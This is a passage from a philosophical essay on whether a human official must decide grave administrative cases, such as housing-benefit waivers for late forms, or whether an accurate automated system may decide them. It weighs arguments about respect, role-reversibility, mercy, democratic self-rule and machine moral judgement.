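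It matters who makes the choice. In the example, nobody decided that 24 per cent was the right reduction. A system trained on old files might arrive at that figure because lenient officials had handled more of the files. The legal scholar Sancho McCann warns that algorithms can restrict discretion that the legislature expects officials to exercise. If the statute requires officials to consider each tenant's circumstances, the agency has no authority to substitute a single figure produced by its software. The legislature has the authority to make that change and could do so openly.

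Legislators can't choose the reduction for every case in advance, however, because one that suits a parent working nights may be wrong for a student or a man just out of hospital. They could instead write a formula that gives points for children, illness and earlier warnings. Chang doubts that such problems can be reduced to numbers, because there may be no true weight for each factor, but legislators can stipulate weights, as they do when they set the standard fine. Weights that work for most tenants may still give an unacceptable result for an unusual one, so the agency would need a way to decide unusual cases without the formula.

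The demand for consistency weakens as cases become more unusual, because there are fewer similar cases to compare them with. Suppose a social worker must decide whether an orphaned child should live with an elderly grandmother who adores her or with younger foster parents near her school. Both answers may be defensible, no other family is quite the same, and no legislature could have made the choice in advance. This case supports Tasioulas's argument much better than the example of the fine does.

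Even here, the defender of human discretion has to explain why a person should choose, when a machine or a coin would also pick one of the two defensible answers. Chang has argued in other work that when reasons don't settle a choice, people can commit to one option and so give themselves a new reason to pursue it. A social worker who commits to the grandmother might visit every week, arrange help with the school run and fight for a bigger flat. That would help the child a great deal. But the commitment would help less if the social worker closed the file the same afternoon, and some social workers would do just as much for a placement that a system had picked.

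## What is owed to the person being judged

Suppose the housing agency's system was right to refuse the waiver. The claimant was nursing a dying brother, but in the same month they renewed a passport and applied for a parking permit, and a panel of senior adjudicators would have concluded that the claimant could have sent the housing form too. The claimant can't complain of a mistake, but they may still feel that a person should have read the note and decided before the agency stopped the money for their rent.

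### Two kinds of respect

People often say that everyone deserves equal respect, but also that some people deserve more respect than others. In *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977), the American philosopher Stephen Darwall explained how both can be true. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or conduct, so it varies with merit. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to act. Carla might admire the claimant for looking after the brother, and think much less of someone who forgot the form during a long holiday. But she owes both the same recognition respect, so she may not lie to either about their right to appeal.

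This definition concerns how people decide what to do and doesn't specify when they must decide. The agency's managers could give proper weight to the fact that claimants are persons while designing the late-form system, for example by paying for thorough tests and a quick appeals process. They could do this without meeting the claimant.

Darwall's later work gave the person on the receiving end a more active part. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, he argues that rights, dignity and moral obligation all involve "second-personal" reasons, which depend on one person's authority to make a demand of another. In his best-known example, someone is standing on another person's foot. The person in pain could point out the pain, which gives anyone nearby a reason to help. Or they could demand that the one standing on their foot move, which gives that person in particular a reason to move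 and makes them answerable to the person in pain. Darwall adds that people don't always have to comply with such demands, but must at least consider them.

The claimant's note makes a demand of this kind by asking the agency to take the brother's illness into account, so on Darwall's theory the agency owes it consideration. It is less clear that an official has to be the one who considers it. A bank has to answer for how it handles complaints, but it may let software refund a wrong charge. Similarly, the agency needs people who can explain a refusal when a claimant asks about it, though they might not have to make the original decisions.

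According to a review of his 2006 book, *The Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall holds that moral demands must rest on principles that free and rational people could accept, or at least could not reasonably reject. The reviewer notes that Darwall doesn't say much about which principles those are. His theory therefore doesn't settle what claimants may demand, and anyone who thinks they may demand a human decision needs a further argument.

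### Susienka's argument

Susienka offers one. Besides the losses to officials and citizens, Susienka thinks that handing over grave decisions wrongs the people they concern. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A grave decision about a person must show them recognition respect.
2. It does so only if a moral agent takes the decision on as their own and grasps what it means for this particular person's life.
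3. An AI system cannot do this.
4. So leaving a grave decision to an AI system wrongs the person, even if human experts would have decided the same way.

Premise 2 requires what Susienka calls "bearing the moral weight". The examples include a defendant who receives a life sentence and a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment. Susienka is most concerned with people who already have duties to the person they judge, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. The complaint applies even when the machine makes no mistake, so it differs from the common worry that nobody will answer for a machine's mistakes. Susienka also considers a court in which AI applies the same unbiased standard to every defendant. The court would treat them all alike, but no judge would have recognised any of them as an equal in a vulnerable position.

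Susienka leaves the public to judge which decisions are serious enough, and suggests those about liberty, health and relationships. Decisions that could make someone lose their home are a plausible addition.

Premise 1 is easy to accept, but it doesn't require anyone to look at an individual case. If legislators abolished the housing benefit, thousands of people might lose their homes without a hearing. As Huq points out, American law gives individuals no right to take part when legislation changes their rights. The legislators could still show recognition respect by thinking hard about what abolition would do to people like the claimant. So the argument for individual attention depends on premise 2.

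A defender of premise 2 might describe a doctor who checks a phone while reading out a terminal diagnosis. The diagnosis may be correct, but the doctor has insulted the patient. However, the doctor chose not to pay attention, whereas a machine can't pay attention at all. The defender can reply that the agency chose not to use its caseworkers. Whether that is an insult seems to depend on the agency's reasons. If it replaced the caseworkers only to save money, claimants could fairly feel that it thought little of them. If it replaced them because they wrongly refused more people than the machine does, it acted out of concern for claimants.

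Premise 2 also has a rival. Humphries (2021), in *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect*, starts from Darwall's later account and argues that recognition respect gives people reason to embrace the republican ideal of non-vulnerability. (Republicans in this sense think that people are unfree when others can interfere with them at will.) On a view like this, the claimant most needs secure standing, which published criteria and a right of appeal help to provide. Carla's sympathy matters less, and her discretion could even be a threat, because claimants whose rent depends on her goodwill have to please her.

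### The official who signs without reading

When Carla had one minute to sign each refusal, she didn't know what her signature meant for the claimant. Before the agency had a system, Ana refused waivers without reading the notes, and she didn't know either. If premise 2 is true, both wronged their claimants as much as a fully automated refusal would have.

Susienka accepts this, at least for officials like Carla, and argues that someone who merely reports an AI system's conclusion has not taken responsibility for it. On this argument, each case needs a human decision-maker with enough time to consider it. Suppose the agency receives 20,000 late forms a year and a caseworker needs 20 minutes to consider one properly. That is about 6,700 hours of work, or roughly four full-time caseworkers, which a housing agency could probably afford. An immigration office with long files might need hundreds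 of extra staff, and without them its human decisions would fail Susienka's test too.

Huq thinks a human decision can be less dignified than a machine's. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger airs people's flaws, ranks people in a hurry and may take a dislike to them. A claimant might well rather deal with a machine than describe a brother's last weeks to an official across a desk. Susienka would let people have an AI judge if they wanted one. That concession suggests that claimants can ask for human attention, but an agency need not impose it on all of them.

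Susienka defends premise 3 by arguing that AI lacks self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that people share. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion follows only if no human takes responsibility for the judgement. Susienka says that respect requires a human agent to endorse the judgement for this person. A caseworker could do that by reading the note, agreeing with the system's refusal and explaining it to the claimant.

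If Carla disagrees with the system and has to sign anyway, her endorsement is a formality. But if she can overrule the system whenever she likes, the agency is back to her error rate of 12 cases in 100, compared with the system's 5.

The agency could instead send every file on which Carla and the system disagree to the senior panel. Since there are only two possible answers, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong by the panel's standard. That would be between 7 files in 100, if Carla also makes all 5 of the system's mistakes, and 17, if they never make the same mistake. The panel would correct all of these, leaving only the files that both get wrong, at most 5 in 100. The results would be at least as good as the system's own, and a person would have taken responsibility for each decision. The arrangement costs money, and it works only if Carla forms her own view before she sees the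 system's answer.

Susienka's conclusion also has trouble with favorable decisions. Correctly granting a waiver is as grave a decision as refusing one, because the claimant's home depends on it, yet few claimants who received a waiver would feel wronged that nobody had read the note. Susienka's main examples are all bad news, and people may want a person involved mainly because bad news is hard to accept from something they can't question. That would be a reason to have someone explain refusals and listen to replies, rather than to have a person make every grave decision. Susienka could answer that a harmless wrong is still a wrong, as when a stranger lets himself into an empty house and leaves without touching anything. But the homeowner would object on finding out, and most claimants with a waiver probably wouldn't.

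### Judged by what other people did

Susienka's second complaint is that AI systems judge people by statistics about others. A defendant may get a harsher result because of a postcode or a parent's conduct. "I deserve a judgment about my case," Susienka writes, "not a report about people like me". This complaint is separate from the first, since a conscientious judge could also rely on a table of reoffending rates.

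A patient considering an operation has good reason to ask how many people survive it, so Susienka goes too far in adding that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. But one person can belong to several groups with different rates. Suppose past caseworkers granted waivers to 30 per cent of people whose forms were more than 40 days late, and to 80 per cent of people who mentioned a dying relative. Neither figure is simply the chance that a claimant in both groups deserves a waiver. Engineers can narrow the group by recording more facts, but the system will still treat two people alike if they differ only in something it hasn't recorded.

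People also generalise when they judge. Carla may believe the note because people seldom invent a dying brother, or doubt it because she caught two people doing so last month. The Dutch official who judged a student's finances by a car made a poor generalisation. Huq points out that governments require seatbelts and vaccinations because of evidence about whole populations, and sees no obvious objection to using such evidence for predictions about bail or parole. Engineers can also give a system information about the individual.

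Huq finds a narrower version of the complaint more persuasive, and illustrates it with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from this that the screen is blue now. A friend walks past the laptop and sees that the screen is blue. If it later turned out that the screen wasn't blue, the owner could put the mistake down to chance, but the friend might wonder whether something was wrong with her eyes. Only the friend's belief depended on the colour of the screen at that moment.

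If nine in ten late claimants who mention a dying relative had made the relative up, a system that refused them all would be right about nine times in ten, but it would refuse this claimant whether or not the brother existed. Checking a letter from the hospital would make the decision depend on what was true of the claimant. American courts have made a similar distinction by refusing to hold people liable for injuries on "mathematical chances" alone.

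Huq thinks the distinction matters mainly for deterrence, because people have less reason to behave well if the decision doesn't depend on what they do. Huq argues that deterrence is the state's interest, so the individual has no complaint, and that officials mostly use machine learning for predictions, not findings about the past. But individuals have an interest too, because an honest claimant wants their honesty to affect whether they keep their home. And whether someone had "good cause" depends partly on what happened, so the complaint applies to that decision.

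This complaint is about evidence, though, and doesn't favour human decision-makers as such. It would apply to a caseworker who refused the claimant because "they all say that", but not to an automated system that checked the hospital letter.

### What people could reasonably endorse

In *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham propose a test for when an institution may subject people to an automated system. Their account of autonomy, given in another chapter, *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (2021), is closer to personal autonomy than to Kant's moral autonomy, but they derive their test partly from Kant. They borrow Korsgaard's argument that anyone who values their own capacity to decide what matters must value the same capacity in others. They add Rawls's idea that reasonable people accept fair terms of cooperation as long as others do.

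The Reasonable Endorsement Test permits an action only if it fits principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. A person can't reasonably reject a principle just because it burdens them. They have to compare their own burden with the burdens that the alternatives would put on others.

Rubel and colleagues name four factors that affect whether people could endorse a system: how reliable it is, whether it judges them on things they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and whether it burdens some groups more than others. One of their cases concerns Teresa Wagner and Jennifer Braeuner, two teachers in Tennessee. The state's scoring system had no tests for the subjects they taught, so it judged them partly on school-wide results. Observers had rated their lessons highly, but the school-wide results lowered their overall scores.

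| Factor | The Tennessee teachers | The late-form system |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The scores didn't track how well the two women taught | The senior panel agrees with it in 95 cases out of 100 |
| Responsibility | The scores came from subjects they didn't teach | Acceptable if it considers the claimant's conduct and circumstances, but not if it relies on a postcode |
| Stakes | Wagner lost a bonus, and Braeuner lost the chance to be considered for tenure | The claimant may lose their home |
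| Relative burden | The system may have favoured mathematics teachers | Acceptable unless, for example, people who write poorly get more wrong refusals |

Rubel and colleagues also describe a Houston school district that used similar scores to dismiss teachers. The district refused to correct clerical errors because that would have meant rerunning the whole analysis, which would have changed other teachers' results. No teacher could reasonably endorse losing a job this way. In Darwall's terms, the district wasn't even prepared to consider the teachers' demands.

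A well-designed late-form system could do well on all four factors, while an office full of caseworkers like Ana would do badly. The test therefore gives claimants strong grounds to object to bad systems, but not yet to insist on a human decision. Rubel and colleagues say their list isn't complete, so a defender of discretion could add a fifth factor, whether a person considers each case.

The defender would then have to show that claimants could reasonably insist on human attention. If caseworkers decide alone, 7 more people in every 100 get a wrong decision than under the system, and some of them may lose their homes. Their objection to keeping the caseworkers seems stronger than the objection of someone whom the system correctly refused but who wanted a person to decide. The demand for human attention would be much more reasonable if caseworkers were as accurate as the system, or worked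 with it and a senior panel, because meeting it would then cost only money.

Hill, in *Algorithm Evaluation Without Autonomy*, attacks the test with an imaginary case. After a nuclear war, an AI takes good care of the few survivors, but it will torture and kill them all if they ever agree on a moral principle. It would surely be permissible for one survivor to hug another. Yet the survivors couldn't reasonably endorse any principle that permits hugging, because they would die if they all endorsed it. Rubel and colleagues could reply that the threat gives the survivors a reason to avoid agreeing, but no reason to object to hugging.

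Hill's other objection is harder to answer. The argument about the Tennessee case is persuasive only because of the four factors, and people who reject the theory of autonomy can use them too. Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, will object to unreliable scores because they lead to bad staffing decisions. Virtue ethicists, who ask what a person of good character would do, will say that such a person wouldn't judge an art teacher by other people's algebra lessons. Hill therefore suggests a Convergence Test, which the use of an algorithm fails when common sense and every plausible moral theory agree that it is wrong.

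Hill is right that nobody needs a theory of autonomy to condemn the Tennessee scores, but the theories don't always agree. Suppose firing the lowest-scoring teachers raised pupils' results overall, although some of those teachers were good at their jobs. A consequentialist might accept the firings, while Rubel and colleagues would say each good teacher who was fired still has a complaint. The Convergence Test also yields no verdict on a late-form system that decides better than caseworkers do, because many consequentialists would welcome it and Susienka would object.

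### Taking part and giving reasons

Susienka lists Huq and Tasioulas as advocates of a right to a human decision. But Huq's article, "A Right to a Human Decision," concludes that none of the justifications it examines supports the right in general.

One justification is that people value taking part in a decision about themselves, even when it makes no difference to the result. Huq looks for evidence of this interest in the right of American criminal defendants to represent themselves, which they have even if they would do better with a lawyer. Most defendants use a lawyer, and Huq infers that the law protects their choice of who speaks for them more than participation itself. Those who represent themselves may not understand the formal procedures, and Huq thinks a defendant baffled by a courtroom may be little better off than one baffled by an algorithm. This is a fair criticism of courts,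 but it might equally be a reason to make them easier to follow. Huq acknowledges that existing practice is only a rough guide to what people deserve.

Huq also argues that neither human nor automated decisions are generally more transparent. Nobody can look inside Carla's mind, and scientists have no accepted theory of how thought arises in the brain. People guess what others believe and ask them questions, though the answers may be insincere. Engineers can test an automated system by changing one fact on the claimant's form and seeing whether the result changes. They can't do this with Carla because she would remember the first version.

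Claimants who ask why the agency refused them usually want a reason that the agency will stand by, rather than an account of what caused the decision. If Carla writes that a brother is not a close relative, the claimant can dispute it, a tribunal can overrule it, and the next claimant can hold the agency to it. If engineers find that the system favours long notes, that explains the refusal but doesn't justify it. A machine could still supply such a reason, provided the agency adopts it as its own and changes the decision if the reason turns out to be bad.

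Huq replies that officials often give no reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Huq adds that people build their reasons into a system when they design it, which can protect claimants from arbitrary treatment. But designers can only build in reasons they thought of. If nobody on the design team considered people who nurse a sibling, no one has answered the point the claimant makes in the note.

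A small study suggests that people want more than an explanation. In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020) ran five workshops in which 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and enforcing the law. Participants expected AI to do mechanical tasks well but to apply rigid criteria, and thought it largely incapable of morally complex judgements. They felt such systems lacked the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around them, which the researchers termed "negotiability". The workshops took place in late 2019, before most people had tried to negotiate with a chatbot, so expectations may have changed. Negotiation also favours people who are good at it, which is one reason agencies have formal criteria.

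The best argument for letting people respond is that they may know something the system doesn't. Huq discusses the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman to whom the authorities refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq raises three difficulties for anyone who wants to base a right to a human decision on such cases:

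- **False claims:** people with bad cases will appeal too, and officials will believe some of them. Wealth or education may predict who appeals better than merit does, and each wrongly reversed refusal takes money from someone who needs it.
- **Fixed rules:** where the law lists the facts that matter, as a speed limit does, new reasons can't change the result.
- **Better repairs:** if a system ignores a relevant fact, engineers can add it for everyone, which helps more people than correcting one case.

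The first difficulty depends on how easily officials can check what people tell them. Documents can confirm a mistaken identity or a brother's death, but not a claim to have felt overwhelmed. The second difficulty has little force against an open-ended standard like "good cause". Huq responds that officials who apply a standard thousands of times tend to develop detailed rules that cover the relevant facts. Those rules will cover the common facts, but the people most likely to need a hearing are those with unusual excuses.

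The third difficulty is a good reason to repair the system, but the repair comes too late for a claimant who has already lost their home. The agency can also review that claimant's case, and Huq accepts that individual reviews may help reveal faults in a system. A successful appeal from someone who nursed a sibling could show the engineers which fact to add.

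## Being judged by fellow citizens

The agency stops the claimant's benefit in the public's name, so other citizens may also have a stake in who makes the decision. A people governs itself when its members make the laws they live under. Some writers think self-government also requires citizens to apply those laws to one another.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) develop this argument in detail in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They expect the usual defence of human judges, that people catch errors machines miss, to "wear thin" as technology improves. So they ask what reason would remain to keep human judges if machines decided better.

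### Role reversal

Their answer is a principle they call role-reversibility: people who judge others should be open to judgement under the same rules. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, citizens rule themselves as equals.
2. A judgement is an act of self-rule only if the person judging and the person judged could have changed places.
3. A machine can't change places with the person it judges, because it has no liberty or home to lose.
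4. So a machine's judgement is not an act of self-rule, however accurate it is.

Frank Pasquale's 2019 review in Jotwell quotes Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's explanation of step 2. The judge should be able to say that we chose these constraints for ourselves, and that someone else happens to answer to them this time. The judged person should be able to say that we do the judging ourselves, and that someone else happens to be doing it this time. If Carla refuses the waiver, she and the claimant could each say their part, because the claimant might have had her job and she might have had the dying brother. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think that without role reversal, citizens would receive judgements as people once received the words of an oracle.

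Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors are themselves subject to the criminal law and return to ordinary life under it when the trial ends. They respond as human beings rather than as officials, which makes the legal system recognise the burden a judgement places on the person who receives it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this has value even when a judge would have reached the same verdict, so their case doesn't depend on jurors knowing right from wrong better than judges do. They consider it one of the best reasons for keeping juries, though they don't claim it explains why juries first arose.

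More generally, they hold that role reversal has intrinsic value even if it makes decisions no more accurate. But something with intrinsic value can still be outweighed. With 20,000 late forms a year, and error rates of 12% for caseworkers and 5% for the system, keeping the caseworkers would mean 1,400 more wrong decisions a year. That is a lot of errors to accept in order to be judged by an equal.

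Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They address this remark to "sci-fi enthusiasts", but it follows from the principle and sets a demanding condition. Pasquale points out that engineers could program a robot to frown when a court seizes its assets, but that this would only simulate dismay. A robot that decided housing claims would need a home it could lose and some reason to mind losing it. Building a machine that could suffer from homelessness, just so that it could judge claimants, would be hard to justify as a way to help them.

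### Judges who will never need housing benefit

Carla could lose her job and need housing benefit herself, but a senior judge with a large pension and no mortgage will almost certainly never need it. An immigration judge who was born a citizen can't normally be deported. Whether these judges satisfy the principle depends on what "could have changed places" means.

| What role reversal might require | Wealthy judge in a housing appeal | Citizen judge in a deportation case | AI system |
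|---|---|---|---|
| The same rule applies to the judge | Yes | No | No |
| The judge might realistically face such a decision | No | No | No |
| With different luck, the judge might have been in that position | Yes | Yes | No |
| The judge can grasp what the decision would mean for someone | Yes, perhaps with effort | Yes, perhaps with effort | Disputed |

The first version allows the wealthy judge to decide housing appeals, but only on a technicality. The second excludes many current judges. An agency that took it seriously would have former claimants hear appeals, or would choose a panel of renters by lot. That might be a good reform, but it doesn't defend human decision-making as it now exists.

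The third version fits best with Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's remark that role reversal gives judgement a "there but for the grace of god" dynamic. It also distinguishes all human judges from the machine, as they want. But it makes citizenship irrelevant. A foreign judge, too, could have been born here and fallen behind with the rent, yet a people judged entirely by foreigners would hardly be ruling itself.

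Pasquale's reading is closest to the fourth version. Pasquale thinks people should be able to plead their case to someone who understands, "on a visceral level", the need that losing benefits creates. Pasquale also objects to having people merely gather data for a machine that makes the final decision, as Australian aged-care assessors do, and cites *Morgan v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held that the one who hears must decide. This version explains why a wealthy judge can still be a good one. But it requires only that the judge understand, and a judge could understand poverty perfectly while being exempt from every rule that applies to the poor. It returns the argument to what the individual claimant is owed and leaves out self-rule.

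### Whether role reversal is only a means

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. A democracy may need role reversal while its judges are human, but it might no longer need it if AI judges could secure the same ends in another way. More generally, Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that when new technology changes the circumstances, people should examine a form and its purpose separately, because the two may have gone together for so long that people no longer distinguish them.

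An official who is exempt from parking rules, for example, might enforce them spitefully or excuse friends. Making officials pay their own fines gives them a reason to keep the rules fair. A computer wouldn't act from spite or friendship, so exempting it doesn't create this danger. A minister who wants to cut spending might still commission a harsh system, but legislators could deal with that by applying the system to ministers and its designers, without having a person decide each case.

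Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that role reversal has intrinsic value and isn't only a safeguard. Afrouzi's reply still puts pressure on them to say what the value is, once other arrangements provide fairness and care. Their best candidate is self-rule, so they need to show that citizens can't rule themselves through a machine they have chosen. (Afrouzi isn't defending AI judges in general, and argues against them on a different ground in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024).)

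### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role reversal makes mercy easier. They hold that a humane legal system needs mercy and that it can't be automated, even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, says that justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is undeserved and legal rules can't fully explain it. The summary says only that mercy will be "far harder to automate".

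The claimant who renewed a passport while nursing their brother could have sent the housing form too, so the refusal was correct. Carla might remember how many letters she left unopened when her own mother was ill, and want to excuse the claimant anyway. That would be mercy rather than equity, because equity corrects a rule that gives an unjust result, and here the rule gave the right one.

Suppose programmers tried to automate her response with a rule that forgives one late form from anyone recently bereaved. The rule would turn mercy into something bereaved claimants are owed, which seems to support Henderson and Brennan-Marquez. However, Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, thinks it is obvious that rules can embody mercy, and gives the example of sentencing guidelines that treat an offender's repentance as a ground for leniency. Legislators who write such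 a guideline are being merciful, and a computer could carry out their wishes.

A computer might be unable to provide mercy that goes beyond every rule. A program could randomly forgive one in fifty claimants who were correctly refused. Their relief would be undeserved, but it would be more like winning a raffle than receiving mercy, because nobody decided to spare them.

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether public officials should show mercy at all. *Mercy in Context*, an article in a *Texas Law Review* symposium on mercy, quotes Jeffrie Murphy's description of mercy as "a vice" that comes from dangerous sentimentality. It also cites Dan Markel, who argues that mercy towards an offender undermines "a basic norm of reciprocity and fair dealing". Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff are among mercy's defenders.

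Role reversal increases the risk that mercy will be uneven. Carla will find it easier to think "that could have been me" about a claimant who resembles her, so she may show mercy mostly to people of her own age and background. Even if mercy is worth that risk, she doesn't need to decide every case of a late form. A legislature could let the system decide and give a small group of officials the power to overturn correct refusals out of mercy, much as a president can pardon people the courts have rightly convicted.

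### Voting to automate

Suppose the parties campaign on the late-form system, voters elect a government that supports it, and the legislature passes it into law. Citizens could then say that they chose this way of deciding, and that this time the decision happened to go against someone else. That is close to what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want them to say.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automating official discretion can make citizens more free and equal. They start from theories on which people are free and equal when nobody dominates or outranks them. On that view, claimants gain something when they no longer have to please Carla.

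The philosopher Zsolt Kapelner (2019), in *Why not Rule by Algorithms?*, accepts part of this but reaches the opposite conclusion. Kapelner imagines that algorithms gradually take over legislation, government and perhaps the courts. They govern much better than people do, nobody controls them, and they have no wishes of their own. Kapelner thinks equality would survive because no person's will would govern anyone else, whereas rule by human experts would place some citizens above others.

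Citizens would be less free under algorithmic rule, because what they want would no longer affect their laws. Kapelner compares them to someone with a chip in their brain, implanted by a scientist. Whenever the person is about to make a career decision, the chip switches off their deliberation and picks an option at random. The scientist never interferes again, so nobody else's will has replaced the person's. The person is still less free, because what they want no longer affects their career.

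Kapelner considers the objection that people aren't unfree just because their wishes have no effect. For example, nobody lacks political freedom because they can't breathe in outer space. Kapelner replies that the rule of algorithms is different because citizens created it and could change it, even if that took a major effort.

But this also weakens the comparison with the chip. If citizens can change the arrangement, their wishes still count for something. Someone who asked for the chip and could have it removed on request would be much freer than the person in Kapelner's example. The housing agency has also automated only one kind of decision, and voters still choose the legislature that sets the deadline. They didn't vote on individual late forms when caseworkers handled them, either. Kapelner rightly warns that partial automation can also reduce democratic control, but whether it does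 depends on how much control citizens keep.

Citizens who let an automated system decide cases could lose control over those decisions without noticing. A vote for the system isn't a vote on whether nursing a brother counts as good cause, because the system's answer comes from old case files. After twenty years without caseworkers, a legislature that wanted people to decide again might find nobody who knew how. Legislators could reduce these risks by publishing the system's results, voting on the disputed questions, and making the system's authority expire every five years unless they renewed it.

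Another problem is that most voters may never claim housing benefit. If they automate decisions about it but keep human officials for disputes about their own property, they are choosing for others what they won't accept for themselves. Role reversal is more useful here for testing the voters than for testing the judge. The Dutch system for tax returns does better on this test, because most of the people who vote for it also have to file returns.

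### Reciprocity between officials and citizens

Even a fair vote might leave out the reciprocity that Tasioulas argues human judgement makes possible. In this relationship, officials and citizens recognise each other's capacity to act for reasons and exercise their own. Citizens guide their conduct by the law, and officials commit themselves to applying the same law. In a trial, the parties argue their case, and the judge's reasons can show that the judge has considered what they said. Juries widen this relationship by letting citizens without legal training judge as well.

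Tasioulas finds reciprocity both among members of a political community and among human beings in general. His account fits the deportation case better than role reversal does, because the judge and the person facing deportation can reason with each other about the law even though only one of them is a citizen.

Part of this reciprocity doesn't need a human judge. The claimant can plan around a published 30-day deadline whether Carla or a computer enforces it. But reciprocity also needs an official who commits to a decision, and Tasioulas thinks a vote to automate can't supply that commitment. He grants that people remain answerable for designing and adopting a system. But they answer to everyone it affects, as a group, whereas a judge answers to one person for one decision. If the claimant asks a legislator about the refusal, the legislator can defend the system but may know nothing about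 the brother.

Some people seem to want this more personal kind of answer. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even when they know the judge might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Her report is an impression, and offenders may hope that a human judge will make mistakes in their favour. Tasioulas still sees some wisdom in the preference, because a losing party can value that someone took responsibility for the decision.

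He accepts that reciprocity is worth little if the decisions are systematically wrong or the law is grossly unjust, and that better decisions might outweigh it, so he would compare the gains and losses for each proposed use of AI. Critics may also object that he compares machines with ideal judges, when real ones often fall short. He answers that people can at least expect human judges to try, and can reasonably hope for more from them. That hope would mean little to a claimant whose form went to Ana, who refuses waivers without reading the notes. It would mean more if the agency gave anyone it refused the right to meet an official who had read the file and would either defend or reverse the refusal.

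## Whether a machine can make a moral judgement

Tasioulas wants an official who commits to a decision, and Susienka wants one who grasps what it means for the claimant. Both assume that a machine can do neither. The performance argument requires only that a machine reach the right result. If a machine could also do so for moral reasons, the case for human officials would lose much of its support.

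### A right result and the reason for it

In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis distinguishes the reasons why something happened from the reasons for which someone acted. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, the oversleeping explains their absence, but it isn't a reason for which they stayed away. If they see a doctor because they keep oversleeping, the oversleeping is a reason for which they act.

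Carla might grant a waiver to the claimant who nursed a dying brother because the brother had nobody else. A colleague might grant it because the claimant's handwriting reminds him of his grandmother, and the system might grant it because past caseworkers favoured long letters. If the waiver is correct, only Carla granted it for a reason that makes it correct. Kant would say that the colleague acted in accordance with duty but not from duty.

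AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as judgements about what is right or good, in a sense that doesn't reduce to anything else, and as the point where thought becomes practical. By that standard, the prediction "a caseworker would probably have granted this" is a judgement about caseworkers, not a moral judgement, even if such predictions are accurate 95 times in 100.

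### Whether judgement needs more than rules

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons could never make moral judgements. In the Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), Danaher reduces their first argument to the premises that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can write that judgement down as a complete list of principles, and that nobody can write such a list.

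Purves and colleagues support the claim about lists by citing John McDowell, who thought that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, would seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgement relies on general principles. Purves and colleagues don't commit to an account of what it requires instead. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and judgements about cases until they fit together, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They claim only that a programmed machine can't have any of these.

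Other writers have suggested more requirements. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, mention empathy. Hanna, in *On the Impossibility of Kantbots*, builds self-consciousness, caring, free will and practical agency into the definition of intelligence itself. A longer list makes it easier to conclude that machines fall short, but each item needs an argument that moral judgement requires it and another that machines lack it.

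The claim that a machine needs a written list is the weaker premise. Nobody gave the late-form system a list of good causes. Danaher points out that machine learning lets a system infer its own principles from sample cases, and that engineers might one day copy how a human brain works. Schönecker (2022), in *Kant's Argument from Moral Feelings*, denies that computers can judge morally but won't defend this argument for that conclusion. He asks what a judgement is based on if it doesn't follow a rule. Chance wouldn't distinguish people from computers, since a computer can pick at random. The basis might be a quick, unconscious weighing of considerations, but weighing could follow rules too.

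Purves and colleagues have a second argument, which doesn't depend on lists. A weapon might make fewer factual mistakes than a soldier and carry out its decisions better, but still not act for moral reasons. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a weapon with no moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. Purves and colleagues compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but feels no moral force in them. Most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited sociopaths on purpose. But Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough fall in mistakes could outweigh this objection.

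The housing agency might similarly hire a caseworker who cares nothing for claimants but enjoys puzzles, and who applies "good cause" without error. Much of the unease about him is probably fear of what he would do if nobody were watching. If we assume he never makes mistakes, that fear has no basis, and the unease that remains seems too weak to justify wrongly refusing more people.

### Feeling that one ought to act

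Schönecker's own argument starts from how people know that morality binds them. He thinks that Kant's "fact of reason", the awareness that the moral law binds us, comes through a feeling, which Kant called respect. In outline:

1. Someone who makes a moral judgement grasps that they ought to do something, whatever they want.
2. Human beings grasp this "ought" through the feeling of respect.
3. A feeling exists only if somebody feels it.
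4. Computers feel nothing.
5. So computers can't grasp that they ought to do anything.

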